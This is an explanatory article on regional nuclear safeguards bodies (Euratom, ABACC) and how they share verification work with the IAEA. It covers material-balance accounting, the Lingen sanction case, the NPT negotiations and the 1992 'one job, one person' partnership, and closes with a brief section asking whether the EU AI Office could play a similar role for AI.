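# Regional bodies between states and global inspectorates, from Euratom and ABACC to the EU AI Office

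## What safeguards are and where a regional body fits

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, accounts and inspections that outside inspectors use to verify that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. The Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, applies them almost everywhere. The IAEA (2025) reported 190 states under safeguards in 2024, with more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. In most of these states, a national authority (a government office) keeps the nuclear accounts and deals with IAEA inspectors.

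Two regions also have their own inspectorates. In the European Union, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) checks nuclear material using European Commission inspectors. In South America, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) checks material in its two member states. Both share the work with the IAEA. They are the main precedents for the newer question of whether the EU's AI Office could carry out part of the verification for a worldwide agreement on artificial intelligence.

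A plant in Spain that makes fuel for power reactors receives uranium as an oxide powder and ships it out as finished fuel assemblies. The operator reports its stock and every movement to the Commission's safeguards staff in Luxembourg, and the Spanish government has no right to intervene in that reporting. According to Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), the Commission then checks the figures, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports on changes in stock. Inspectors from both organisations may visit the plant at the same time and check the same drums.

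### What the inspectors look for

For states that have put all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons or other explosive devices, "or for purposes unknown". Material that has left peaceful use without explanation therefore counts as diversion even if inspectors find no bomb programme.

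The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the IAEA counts the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, and the threshold is 25 kg of it in highly enriched uranium or 75 kg in the low-enriched uranium that a fuel plant handles. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A plutonium store therefore needs more frequent checks than a fuel plant.

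Safeguards use fairly ordinary tools. A declaration is the operator's or the state's account of a plant's layout, the material it holds and what has moved. In an inspection, inspectors visit the plant to compare the declaration with its records, and the records with the material, by counting items, weighing containers, taking samples and measuring radiation. A seal is a tag on a container or door that shows whether anyone has opened it, though it does not prevent theft. Seals save inspectors from measuring the same material again at each visit, provided that they also examine the container and how the seal is attached, since someone could remove material through a hole in the container without breaking the seal. Cameras cover some of the periods between visits.

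Most inspections follow a schedule, and the IAEA's standard terms give a week's notice at plants such as the Spanish one. Fuel plants also get random visits at short notice. For these, the operator files its operating data in near real time, in what inspectors call a mailbox declaration, so that it has committed to its figures before it learns of a visit.

Safeguards cannot prove that a state is honest, and the IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible. It aims to provide credible assurance and to deter violations through the risk of early detection.

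### The material balance

Underneath the seals and visits is a piece of bookkeeping. Inspectors divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. For each area and period, usually about a year, the operator works out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the book inventory, which is what ought to be there. The last is the physical inventory, which is what people find when they stop and measure. (Receipts and shipments here stand for all increases and decreases, including measured waste.)

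Suppose a small fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 490 kg. According to its records, 110 kg should remain, but a stocktake shows 109 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether that kilogram is a problem depends on how well the plant can measure. At a reactor, where fuel comes in whole assemblies, the gap should be exactly zero, and anything else points to a mistake or diversion. A plant that handles powder and liquid will almost never get zero, because scales and samples have errors and some material sticks in pipes and filters. For uranium fuel fabrication, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.3% when a plant closes its balance. That is 1.5 kg for the 500 kg that came in, so a gap of 1 kg is well within the expected measurement error. A gap of 6 kg would be four standard deviations and would need an explanation.

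The difficult cases lie in between. If inspectors ask questions whenever the gap exceeds two standard deviations, or 3 kg, an honest plant will exceed that threshold by chance in about one balance out of 44. A thief who takes 1.5 kg will stay below it about five times in six. A lower threshold would catch more thieves but also lead inspectors to question more honest plants. Only better measurement reduces both missed thefts and false alarms.

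The error grows with the amount of material a plant handles. At the same 0.3%, a plant that handles 500 tonnes of uranium a year has a standard deviation of 1.5 tonnes. If the uranium is 4% uranium-235, those 1.5 tonnes contain 60 kg of the isotope, against a significant quantity of 75 kg. For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA's expected figure is 1%, so a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year has an error of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. In big plants, the annual balance therefore cannot by itself rule out the loss of enough material for a bomb. Inspectors add seals and cameras, ask for balances more often, and sum the gaps over several years to see whether they consistently show small losses.

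The calculation also depends on figures the operator supplies. Suppose the small plant's operator steals 5 kg and reports shipments of 495 kg instead of 490 kg. The stocktake now finds 104 kg, and the sum is 100 + 500 − 495 − 104, which is again 1 kg, so the false shipping figure hides the theft. To find it, somebody has to compare the shipper's figure with the buyer's, or measure the shipment independently. A regional body has an advantage in making this comparison. If the Spanish plant sells to a German reactor, both firms report to the Commission, which therefore has both figures.

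Checking nuclear material accounts does not help find uranium that was never recorded in them. Finding undeclared activity, meaning work that a state or operator has not reported, requires other kinds of information and access, so a regional body whose job is to check accounts can help less with it.

### Layers and jobs

Up to four layers can take part: the operator, the national authority, the regional body and the global inspectorate. Their work consists of collecting declarations, inspecting, judging what the evidence means, and imposing sanctions. The table shows who usually does each job in nuclear safeguards.

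| Layer | Declarations | Inspection | Judgement | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Measures material and files reports | Takes its own stock and gives inspectors access | Tests its own balance | None |
| National authority | Collects reports for the IAEA, unless a regional body does | May run national inspections or audits | Tests operators' balances | Depends on national law |
| Regional body | Collects reports for its member states and passes them on | Sends its own inspectors | Reaches its own finding | Euratom can penalise operators |
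| Global inspectorate (IAEA) | Receives reports and matches transfers between states | Sends its own inspectors | Draws a conclusion for each state every year | Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council |

Some of these jobs are easier to hand over than others. Collecting declarations mostly requires one reporting line and one format. In Europe, operators report directly to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) places this duty on any person or firm that sets up or operates an installation for nuclear material, and they should send their reports electronically. The IAEA loses little by receiving these figures second-hand, as long as it can check them.

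Sanctions are best imposed by whichever body has legal power over the wrongdoer. As Mildenstein explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, the Commission can act against a firm directly. The IAEA has no such authority, but its Board of Governors can call on a state to act, report the state to other members and the United Nations, or cut off assistance. The IAEA can also suspend a state's membership rights, though the Board cannot do that alone.

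Inspecting and judging are harder to separate, because a judgement depends on the evidence behind it. The IAEA glossary lists the same task for the operator, the state or regional authority, and the IAEA: checking whether measurement error could account for the unexplained gap. Some of this repetition is deliberate, because the operator does the check to run its plant properly and the IAEA does it in case the operator or the state is lying.

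### Independence and duplication

Every arrangement of this kind raises the questions of whether the global inspectorate can reach an independent conclusion and whether the two organisations duplicate each other's work.

An inspectorate's conclusion is independent, as the term is used here, if it rests on evidence that the inspectorate has obtained or authenticated itself. The inspectorate need not own every instrument. The IAEA allows the use of cameras and other equipment that it shares with a regional body, a state or an operator, but it first authorises the equipment and agrees procedures to protect its own findings. If a component on which the equipment's security depends is compromised, the IAEA cannot use the resulting data for its conclusions.

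A regional body answers to the states whose plants it inspects. A government in Asia or Africa therefore has no particular reason to accept findings from a European body about European plants, even though the body's inspectors may be excellent and neighbours often have good reasons to watch one another.

That caution leads to duplicate inspections, which cost money, interrupt production, and keep a second inspector recounting European drums instead of working somewhere less well covered. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, the safeguards agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and the EU's states without nuclear weapons requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. The IAEA must also take due account of how effective Euratom's system is and work with Euratom to avoid "unnecessary duplication", but it is hard to decide which duplication is unnecessary.

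In a hypothetical store of 60 drums, both Euratom and the IAEA need to know each drum's weight. If each inspectorate weighs every drum, they make 120 weighings and neither depends on the other. If the IAEA simply accepts Euratom's list, 60 weighings are enough, but the IAEA has verified nothing. Alternatively, a Euratom inspector can weigh all 60 drums and an IAEA inspector can reweigh 10 chosen at random, for a total of 70 weighings. If six of the listed weights are false, the IAEA's sample has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. Reweighing 20 drums raises the chance to 92% and the total to 80 weighings. The IAEA thus gets most of the protection of full duplication with far fewer weighings, provided that it chooses the drums and can trust the scale.

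This is the reasoning behind the "one job, one person" rule. Under the rule, one inspector from either organisation performs a task and both organisations use the result, subject to quality control. How much quality control is enough is a matter of judgement.

### AI models, compute and the AI Office

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on data until the model can do useful things such as write text or computer code. The EU's AI Act calls a model that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model, a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the firm that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

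Compute means the chips and processing used to train or run a model. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The nuclear analogy fits chips better than it fits models or training runs. Chips are discrete items, like fuel assemblies, and an inspector could in principle compare a list of serial numbers with the racks in a data centre and expect no difference. A model is a file that someone can copy while leaving the original in place, so a stocktake would show nothing missing. A finished training run leaves no stock of used compute to measure, so an inspector would have to reconstruct the run from records or from instruments that were already in place while it ran.

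The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It could be a regional body in the sense of the table above, but so far it works only for the EU. As of December 2026, no worldwide agreement obliges states to declare AI models or compute for international inspection, and there is no global AI inspectorate like the IAEA with which the AI Office could share reports or inspections.

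## 1957 to 1972: Europe inspects itself and the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes room for it

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it took effect at the start of 1958. The six were short of energy and wanted to build a nuclear industry quickly. They needed American uranium to do so, and they created the inspectorate mainly to get it.

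The United States was the world's leading nuclear supplier in the 1950s. It insisted on being able to track its exports and confirm their civil use, and most of its agreements with individual countries gave it the right to send its own inspectors. As Anna Södersten (2019) explains in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, that right would have infringed Euratom's sovereignty, and the six member states could avoid granting it by having Euratom do the inspecting. They also had a possible German bomb in mind. With European inspectors in the civil plants, none of the six could expect to develop a weapon in secret. The negotiators also discussed banning nuclear weapons outright, but left the ban out of the treaty.

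### What the treaty lets the Commission do

The safeguards chapter runs from Article 77 to Article 85. Under Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its users have declared. It must also see that operators and states follow the treaty's supply rules and honour any safeguards promises Euratom has made to outside countries or organisations, which is the part that mattered to Washington.

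Euratom checks that material is used as declared, whereas the IAEA checks whether it has been diverted from peaceful use. A firm breaks the Euratom rule if it declares uranium for one civil purpose and uses it for another without declaring the change, but a government that openly declares material for weapons does not.

Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must describe its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. A plant that chemically processes used fuel also needs the Commission's approval for its techniques. The IAEA has no such power over operators. Article 79 requires operators to keep records, show them to the Commission, and tell their own government what they send the Commission. Article 80 lets the Commission require owners to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a supervised store until they ask for it back. According to Södersten,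 the Commission does not use this power.

Under Article 81, the Commission consults a government once, before an inspector's first assignment in that country. After that, an inspector who shows credentials has access at all times to all places and data, and to all people whose work involves nuclear material, as far as the task requires. The government may send somebody along if this does not delay the inspector.

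If anyone refuses entry, the Commission applies to the President of the European Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to order the inspection. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. Södersten compares this with EU competition law, under which the Commission investigates suspected infringements, although nuclear inspectors need no suspicion to inspect.

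The treaty treats states and firms separately when something goes wrong. Under Article 82, the Commission can set a state a deadline for ending an infringement and, if the state misses it, go straight to the Court without the exchange of opinions that comes first in ordinary EU cases. Article 83 gives it four sanctions against firms, in rising order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance
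- up to four months under an administrator or board, which the Commission and the national government choose together
- the withdrawal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material

There are no fines on the list. An appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

Article 84 limits the system to the aims of the chapter and exempts some defence material. Article 85 lets the Council, where the member governments sit, adapt the procedures by unanimous vote without a new treaty. The Council had not used this power when Södersten wrote.

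### The Advanced Nuclear Fuels case

The European Commission has placed a firm under administration once. The firm, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, ran a fuel plant with about 200 staff at Lingen in West Germany. According to the Commission's decision *90/413/Euratom* (1990), on 8 May 1990 workers took one box of uranium pellets from a pallet that held four boxes in two containers. They left the pallet outside, next to the store for empty containers, and forgot about it.

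Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for return to the parent company in Richland, Washington. He noticed labels marking the two containers as radioactive, assumed they were empty because of where they stood, and relabelled them. An ordinary haulier drove the load to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane took it to Seattle. Staff at Richland found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had opened the boxes. The Lingen company told the Commission the next day.

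The boxes held about 147 kg of low-enriched material containing roughly 5 kg of uranium-235, or about a fifteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity.

The Commission accepted that this was an accident and not a diversion, but found that the company had failed to announce an export and to record the change in its stock. A series of careless acts had gone unnoticed because nobody made a second check. The Commission considered a warning too mild, so on 1 August it ordered that the company be put under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. The administrators could read any document and give instructions to managers and staff, but their job was to correct the plant's internal rules and see that people followed them. The German government had to agree to the appointments, and did so by letter before the Commission named the board (European Commission 1990).

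The company sued in October. It objected that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, and that the company had already introduced radiation checks on outgoing empty containers. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) records that the plant had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had returned the containers each time without such a mistake. It also notes that the company learned of the missing uranium only from others. The Court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ran out, and by then the company no longer objected to letting the full period run.

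The full judgment came in January 1993 and upheld the sanction. Södersten summarises three arguments that the company lost. The company said the export was a mistake, but the Court held that the Commission had still not known of it in advance. The company also said the infringement was already over, but the treaty does not distinguish between past and continuing infringements. When it called the penalty disproportionate, the Court answered that any breach of these rules by a firm is serious, and that the company's cooperation afterwards was no reason to spare it.

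This is good evidence that the Commission could discipline a private firm within three months of the event. It is much weaker evidence that Euratom could detect a loss, since the American recipient, not Euratom, found the uranium.

Sanctions have been rare. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin lists eight between 1990 and 2006: the Lingen case and seven warnings, two of which the Commission did not publish. *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) added a published warning to a Portuguese research centre, bringing the total to nine sanctions, seven of them published. None involved withdrawing benefits or nuclear material. The bulletin lists no sanctions from the treaty's first three decades. Operators may have behaved well, or the Commission may have preferred to settle problems quietly, but the count alone cannot show which.

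### Nuclear-weapon states and defence material

Five of the eight sanctions up to 2006 fell on operators in Britain and France, both of which have nuclear weapons. This reflects a difference from the global system, in which the IAEA inspects civil plants in these states only under voluntary agreements. Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty forbids discrimination based on the material's intended use, so the Commission checks civil material in France on the same basis as in Germany. Euratom safeguards continued to apply in Britain after it left the EU, until the end of 2020.

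The Commission's safeguards exclude material that is being specially processed for defence needs, or that a military establishment holds after such processing. In a 2005 case about Britain, the Court ruled against the Commission and held that military uses of nuclear energy fall outside the Euratom Treaty altogether. France therefore controls its own weapons material, while European inspectors visit its civil plants.

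In 1957 any of Euratom's six member states could in principle have used the defence exemption. Euratom made a secret weapons programme harder, but it did not oblige members to give up an open one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 introduced that obligation and also threatened Euratom's position as Western Europe's inspectorate.

### The quarrel over self-inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear material. Article III, which covers who applies those safeguards, delayed the negotiations for years.

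George Bunn, the American who led the informal talks on the deadlock, describes it in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006). The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, but West Germany and Italy did not want them at all.

The Soviet Union objected that Europeans would be inspecting themselves. Soviet delegates were still denouncing Euratom's safeguards as "self-inspection" in September 1967, according to a declassified history of the treaty talks released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). The complaint was older than the talks. The historian John Krige (2015), in *Euratom and the IAEA*, describes Euratom's right to run its own safeguards as a burden on the IAEA from the beginning.

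The objection had some merit. Södersten notes that the Commission can post inspectors to their home countries, which the IAEA does not allow. A German official could therefore inspect a German plant, and the Soviet government, which feared a German bomb, had little reason to find this reassuring. Adrian Fisher, an American negotiator, expected most countries outside Euratom to side with Moscow if the Western allies insisted on a special arrangement for Euratom in the treaty.

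The Soviet position was also self-serving. Moscow refused inspection of its own civil plants and treated France as exempt too. But it was willing to let inspectors into its Eastern European allies if West Germany also admitted them, according to an account published by the IAEA.

German and Italian officials disliked the prospect that IAEA inspectors might be Soviet nationals. They also complained that the treaty was discriminatory, because it put controls on the civil nuclear industry of countries without nuclear weapons and left their nuclear-armed competitors free of them. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, wrote to his American counterpart, Dean Rusk, that his government had already given up its demand for universal safeguards but would not accept "double controls" from Euratom and the IAEA together.

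The more serious worry was that France would escape outside control of its civil plants if IAEA inspection made Euratom redundant and Euratom fell apart. France did not intend to sign the new treaty, and as a nuclear-weapon state it would have been exempt from its inspections anyway. Italian officials thought that nuclear investment would move to France if its plants escaped control. The Americans doubted the investment claim, but the legal point was sound, because Euratom was the only inspectorate with a standing right to enter French civil plants.

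Bunn writes that Germany and Italy, besides their concerns about Euratom, were unsure whether they wanted to give up the option of nuclear weapons for good. In October 1967 two senior German officials reportedly urged Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger to block the treaty, and Brandt had to persuade him to take a more moderate position. Belgium and the Netherlands supported the treaty and looked for wording that would preserve both it and Euratom.

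### "Together with other States"

The first American draft, in August 1965, avoided the problem by referring to safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". A later draft left out the inspection article.

The deputy director of the US arms control agency suggested the idea that eventually helped. Euratom's inspectors would do the basic inspecting, like a company's bookkeepers, and the IAEA's would check their work from time to time, like outside accountants. When American officials raised this with experts from the Euratom countries, some of the experts were interested and others opposed it.

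In Geneva, Bunn and one colleague began to talk informally with two Soviet delegates, partly on walks in the mountains. Neither side had authority to change its position. Once the four had a text, the Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. (The head of the American delegation told Rusk privately what had really happened.)

The Soviet delegation formally offered the text on 1 September 1967. Under it, states without nuclear weapons could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Bunn credits the phrase to Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet delegate, while the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin traces the option for groups of states to Euratom's members.

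The phrase meant Euratom without naming it. The Soviet ambassador warned that any attempt to name it would endanger the whole project. The Americans argued that the text had to refer to Euratom in substance, since Euratom legally owned the fissile material in its members' civil plants. (The Court of Justice also relied on that ownership in a 1978 ruling on Euratom's power to make treaties.) The Soviets were willing to let the Americans state publicly that the text allowed an agreement between the two inspectorates.

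West Germany objected that Euratom was an organisation with powers of its own, not simply a group of states acting together, and that nothing in the text limited the IAEA to verifying Euratom's system. The draft also gave states about two years from the treaty's entry into force to conclude an agreement. Several governments feared that the IAEA's standard safeguards might apply automatically if they missed the deadline, which they called a guillotine. The British were less worried. They thought the vague wording might even help, because the Soviets could tolerate an interpretation that they would never accept in writing.

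The drafting was complicated by a disagreement about what the IAEA would check. In October 1967 the European Commission proposed that the IAEA verify the effectiveness of Euratom's controls, in effect auditing its inspectorate, by methods like those in Euratom's existing agreement with the United States. The Commission had said in September that it could not accept more checking by the IAEA than the Americans already did on the material they supplied, and the US arms control agency saw virtually no chance of agreement on those terms.

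On 5 October, Washington told its allies that the IAEA should use Euratom's records and safeguards, provided it could "satisfy itself" that nobody was diverting material. This position lay between fully duplicating Euratom's work and merely inspecting its paperwork. Fisher thought the IAEA would have to rely heavily on Euratom in practice, because Euratom's safeguards worked and the treaty would greatly increase the IAEA's workload. But the American formula did not specify how much IAEA inspectors had to see in person, and neither does the treaty.

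The United States and the Soviet Union presented their agreed text to the Geneva disarmament conference on 18 January 1968, with the phrase about other states still in it. Euratom as a body had not approved it. Its five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but delayed ratification while the IAEA's members negotiated standard terms for the new safeguards agreements. When the head of the American delegation recommended the Soviet draft, he had noted that the five could withhold ratification if the talks became difficult. Until a state ratified, the treaty did not bind it, so the deadline did not apply and the IAEA could not claim safeguards under the treaty. The five used this leverage to protect Euratom's role in the standard terms, and then to negotiate the agreement that they and Euratom signed with the IAEA in 1973.

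## 1973 to 1999: two inspectorates in the same European plants

Euratom, the IAEA and seven states signed a safeguards agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the European Communities that January, signed alongside the five states that had delayed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Specialists call the agreement INFCIRC/193, after its number among the IAEA's information circulars. It has a main text, close to the IAEA's standard terms, and a Protocol on how the two inspectorates work together.

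Under Article 3 of the agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany …* (1973), the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings about the nuclear material itself. The Commission had proposed in 1967 that the IAEA audit Euratom's controls instead. The agreement requires independent measurements, for which IAEA inspectors may measure any nuclear material under the agreement and check the instruments. They may also install their own equipment and seals where the two sides have agreed to it.

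Euratom regained much of this control in the Protocol. IAEA inspectors must only observe Euratom's inspectors whenever observation is enough for the IAEA's purposes. They may do other work if the two sides agreed on it in advance, or if it is essential and urgent and nobody could have foreseen the need. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, concludes that the IAEA has a right to attend and watch routine inspections, while Euratom keeps general control of them and their timing.

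The IAEA's access is also narrower. On routine visits, its inspectors may only examine the accounts and go to agreed "strategic points", whereas Euratom's inspectors may go wherever their task requires. The Commission and the member states can reject individual IAEA inspectors, which partly addressed the German and Italian worry about Soviet nationals. Repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board.

### From the operator's books to Vienna

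Suppose a German fuel plant ships assemblies containing five tonnes of uranium to a Belgian reactor. For each batch, the plant's operator records the date, the weights of uranium and uranium-235, and the material balance areas that the fuel leaves and enters. The operator reports these details to the Commission, the reactor's operator does the same when the fuel arrives, and the Commission updates its central accounts.

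The Commission's monthly reports to the IAEA list all such changes for each material balance area. After a stocktake, the Commission also sends the material balance and a list of every batch on hand. If it has reason to think a plant has lost material beyond an agreed limit, or that a container or building has changed in a way that could have let someone remove material, it must tell the IAEA without delay.

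Information also flows back. The IAEA builds its own inventory from the reports and sends the Commission a statement of the book stock in each area twice a year, so each side can check the other's bookkeeping. It also tells the Commission what its inspections found and what it concluded. (The Commission may keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises for IAEA staff to read there.)

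The Commission processes figures before they reach the IAEA in Vienna, so IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the operator's original records at the plant. They also get Euratom's working papers for inspections they attended and its inspection reports for the others.

### A ceiling on inspection days

The agreement limits how many days the IAEA may spend on routine inspections. An inspection day here means one inspector with access to a plant for up to eight hours. The limit depends on the "effective kilograms" at the plant, a measure that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the mass in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of 4% uranium counts as 1.6.

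If E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, the yearly ceilings are:

- 50 days for a reactor or a sealed store
- 30 × √E days for a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, or 450 days if that is more
- 100 + 0.4 × E days for other plants

A fuel plant that handles 500 tonnes of 4% uranium a year counts as 800 effective kilograms, so the IAEA may spend at most 420 inspector-days a year there. For a plant that handles 900 kg of plutonium, the limit is 900 inspector-days. Sites with five effective kilograms or less get at most one routine inspection a year.

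These are maximums, and the agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum that is still effective. The actual number depends partly on how effective Euratom's safeguards are. The IAEA text lists some evidence of effectiveness, including how promptly the Commission reports, whether operators are independent of its safeguards system, and whether its reports agree with the IAEA's own checks. Euratom could thus earn lighter inspection through its record, although the agreement gives no formula for how much lighter.

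The two organisations also agree on an estimate of the inspection effort for each plant, which becomes the working maximum under normal conditions. This maximum applies only while the Commission keeps supplying reports and carries out its agreed share of the inspections. Euratom therefore could not cut its inspections and still hold the IAEA to the lower figure.

A Liaison Committee of officials from both sides manages all this. It meets at a high level at least once a year to review the estimates and coordination of inspections, and more often at a lower level to settle details for individual plants, such as how many items to sample. If the IAEA thinks the Commission has not met the conditions for an estimate, the committee meets as soon as possible and can propose a new figure. If negotiation fails, a dispute can go to five arbitrators, but according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's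 bulletin, no party to any IAEA safeguards agreement has ever used such a panel.

### Observation and joint teams

At plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the two organisations first used an arrangement called observation. The IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, and they followed Euratom's inspectors and watched them work. Piotr Szymanski, then the Commission's director for nuclear safeguards, describes the arrangement in a paper from a Vienna forum, published by the IAEA (2011).

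Enrichment plants and plants with fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed closer inspection. The two inspectorates used joint teams there to disturb the operator less and avoid duplicate work, and each then drew its own conclusion.

The European Commission (1979) listed joint teams among the solutions that made the agreement workable, and called the results of its long talks with the IAEA "delicate compromises". By then the original rules for calculating inspection effort were no longer suitable, but the Commission feared that updating them would put the compromises at risk. That fear may help explain why both arrangements survived into the 1990s.

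Observation took many inspection days for what it produced. If Euratom sent two inspectors to a plant for five days, the IAEA sent two as well, so the visit took 20 inspection days and yielded one set of measurements. If the IAEA had instead sent one inspector for two days to remeasure a random sample, the visit would have taken 12 inspection days and given the IAEA some measurements of its own. In joint teams, both inspectorates did work, but much of it was the same routine work done twice.

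*Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), by the IAEA officials Sven Thorstensen and Kaluba Chitumbo, reported that fuel fabrication plants took up 60% of the inspection effort under the agreement, though only seven of the 129 facilities it listed were such plants. At two plants that made mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, the IAEA spent 650 and 400 inspection days a year under the joint-team arrangement. At a uranium fuel plant under the observation arrangement, it spent 450. These were extreme cases, but the three plants together used about half of the roughly 3,000 inspection days a year that the IAEA spent in these countries.

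Under the formula above, the IAEA could have spent at most about 450 days at a plant handling 550 tonnes of 4% uranium a year. Taking due account of Euratom was supposed to keep the time spent well below that limit.

The laboratories duplicated each other's work too. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples at plants in the Euratom area. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume Euratom took at least as many, and estimate that about half the combined total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems for the same purpose.

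### The 1991 review and the new partnership

In September 1991 the high-level Liaison Committee set up a working group to look for better ways to cooperate. The group found a great deal of duplication. It also found that the IAEA used far more inspectors for its inspections in Euratom countries than for those elsewhere, even though Europe already had a full inspectorate of its own.

The group recommended ending both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels. It changed how the inspectorates carried out the 1973 agreement but not the agreement itself.

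The best-known part of the 1992 agreement is the principle of "one job, one person". Inspectors in joint teams had often worked this way informally, and the agreement made it the rule, with quality control so that each organisation could still reach its own conclusion. Each also kept the right to decide which activities it needed for that conclusion. If the IAEA thought it needed a particular measurement, Euratom could not declare it unnecessary.

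The two sides also agreed to share laboratories, so they could take and ship fewer samples, and to cooperate on research and training. They would plan inspections together, use common procedures and instruments, and replace inspectors with equipment where possible. They later agreed on a common system to send data directly from plants to Luxembourg and Vienna. Szymanski's IAEA paper cites this as an example of how detailed their joint technical work had become.

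The partnership's plans for ordinary power reactors called for inspectors to verify the fuel once a year at the stocktake and visit three more times at quarterly intervals, with extra inspections when used fuel left the site. One inspector from either organisation could make a quarterly visit for both. Cameras would record what happened between visits, and staff from both organisations would review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

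Under this plan a Euratom inspector could install and remove the sealed camera units without an IAEA colleague. The IAEA needed to know that the camera had covered the right place and that nobody had interfered with it. Each unit therefore had a device that recorded where the inspector had fitted it, and features to reveal tampering. In 1995 the two organisations were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems, so the protection that would let IAEA inspectors stay away was incomplete.

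Putting the partnership into practice took years, partly because each type of plant needed its own procedure. In November 1993 a British minister reported considerable progress but said negotiations were still under way (Hansard, 1993). The two organisations revised the Liaison Committee's procedures that month. In early 1995 they were still preparing to introduce the reactor scheme fully, and several types of plant were not yet under the new arrangements.

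### Inspection days before and after

The biggest reported change was at a uranium fuel plant in Germany, where IAEA inspection days fell from 450 a year to 65. Previously, each IAEA inspector had shadowed a Euratom inspector.

Under the new arrangements, uranium fuel plants had one verified stocktake a year and no more than five routine visits in between, with one inspector at each. Even if every interim visit lasted a full working week, the five would use only 25 of the 65 days, leaving 40 for the stocktake. During the stocktake, inspectors from the two organisations divided the jobs instead of pairing up on each one.

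Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's effort:

| Plant | Days a year before | Days a year after | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 | Fewer visits, and one inspector at interim visits |
| First mixed-oxide plant | About 650 | About 330 | End of a labour-intensive scheme for tracking each mix of material; the plant was also not fully operating |
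| Second mixed-oxide plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later | Usually one IAEA inspector at interim visits, and later more equipment |
| All plants in the states under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 | The new arrangements and the shutdown of two large plants |

Inspectors had been present continuously at the second mixed-oxide plant. The IAEA expected that with cameras and automatic measuring instruments, they would need to be there only four or five days a month and could still detect a loss of plutonium in time.

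The overall drop of 60% overstates what the partnership achieved, because it includes the shutdown of two large plants, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effect of the shutdowns from that of the partnership. The three plants in the table account for 825 of the 1,800 days saved, and some of that saving reflects lower activity at the first mixed-oxide plant. The 86% fall in the German figure is the clearest evidence of the partnership's effect, because Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute it only to changes in inspection practice. A reduction this large was possible only because the IAEA had been doing so much unnecessary work.

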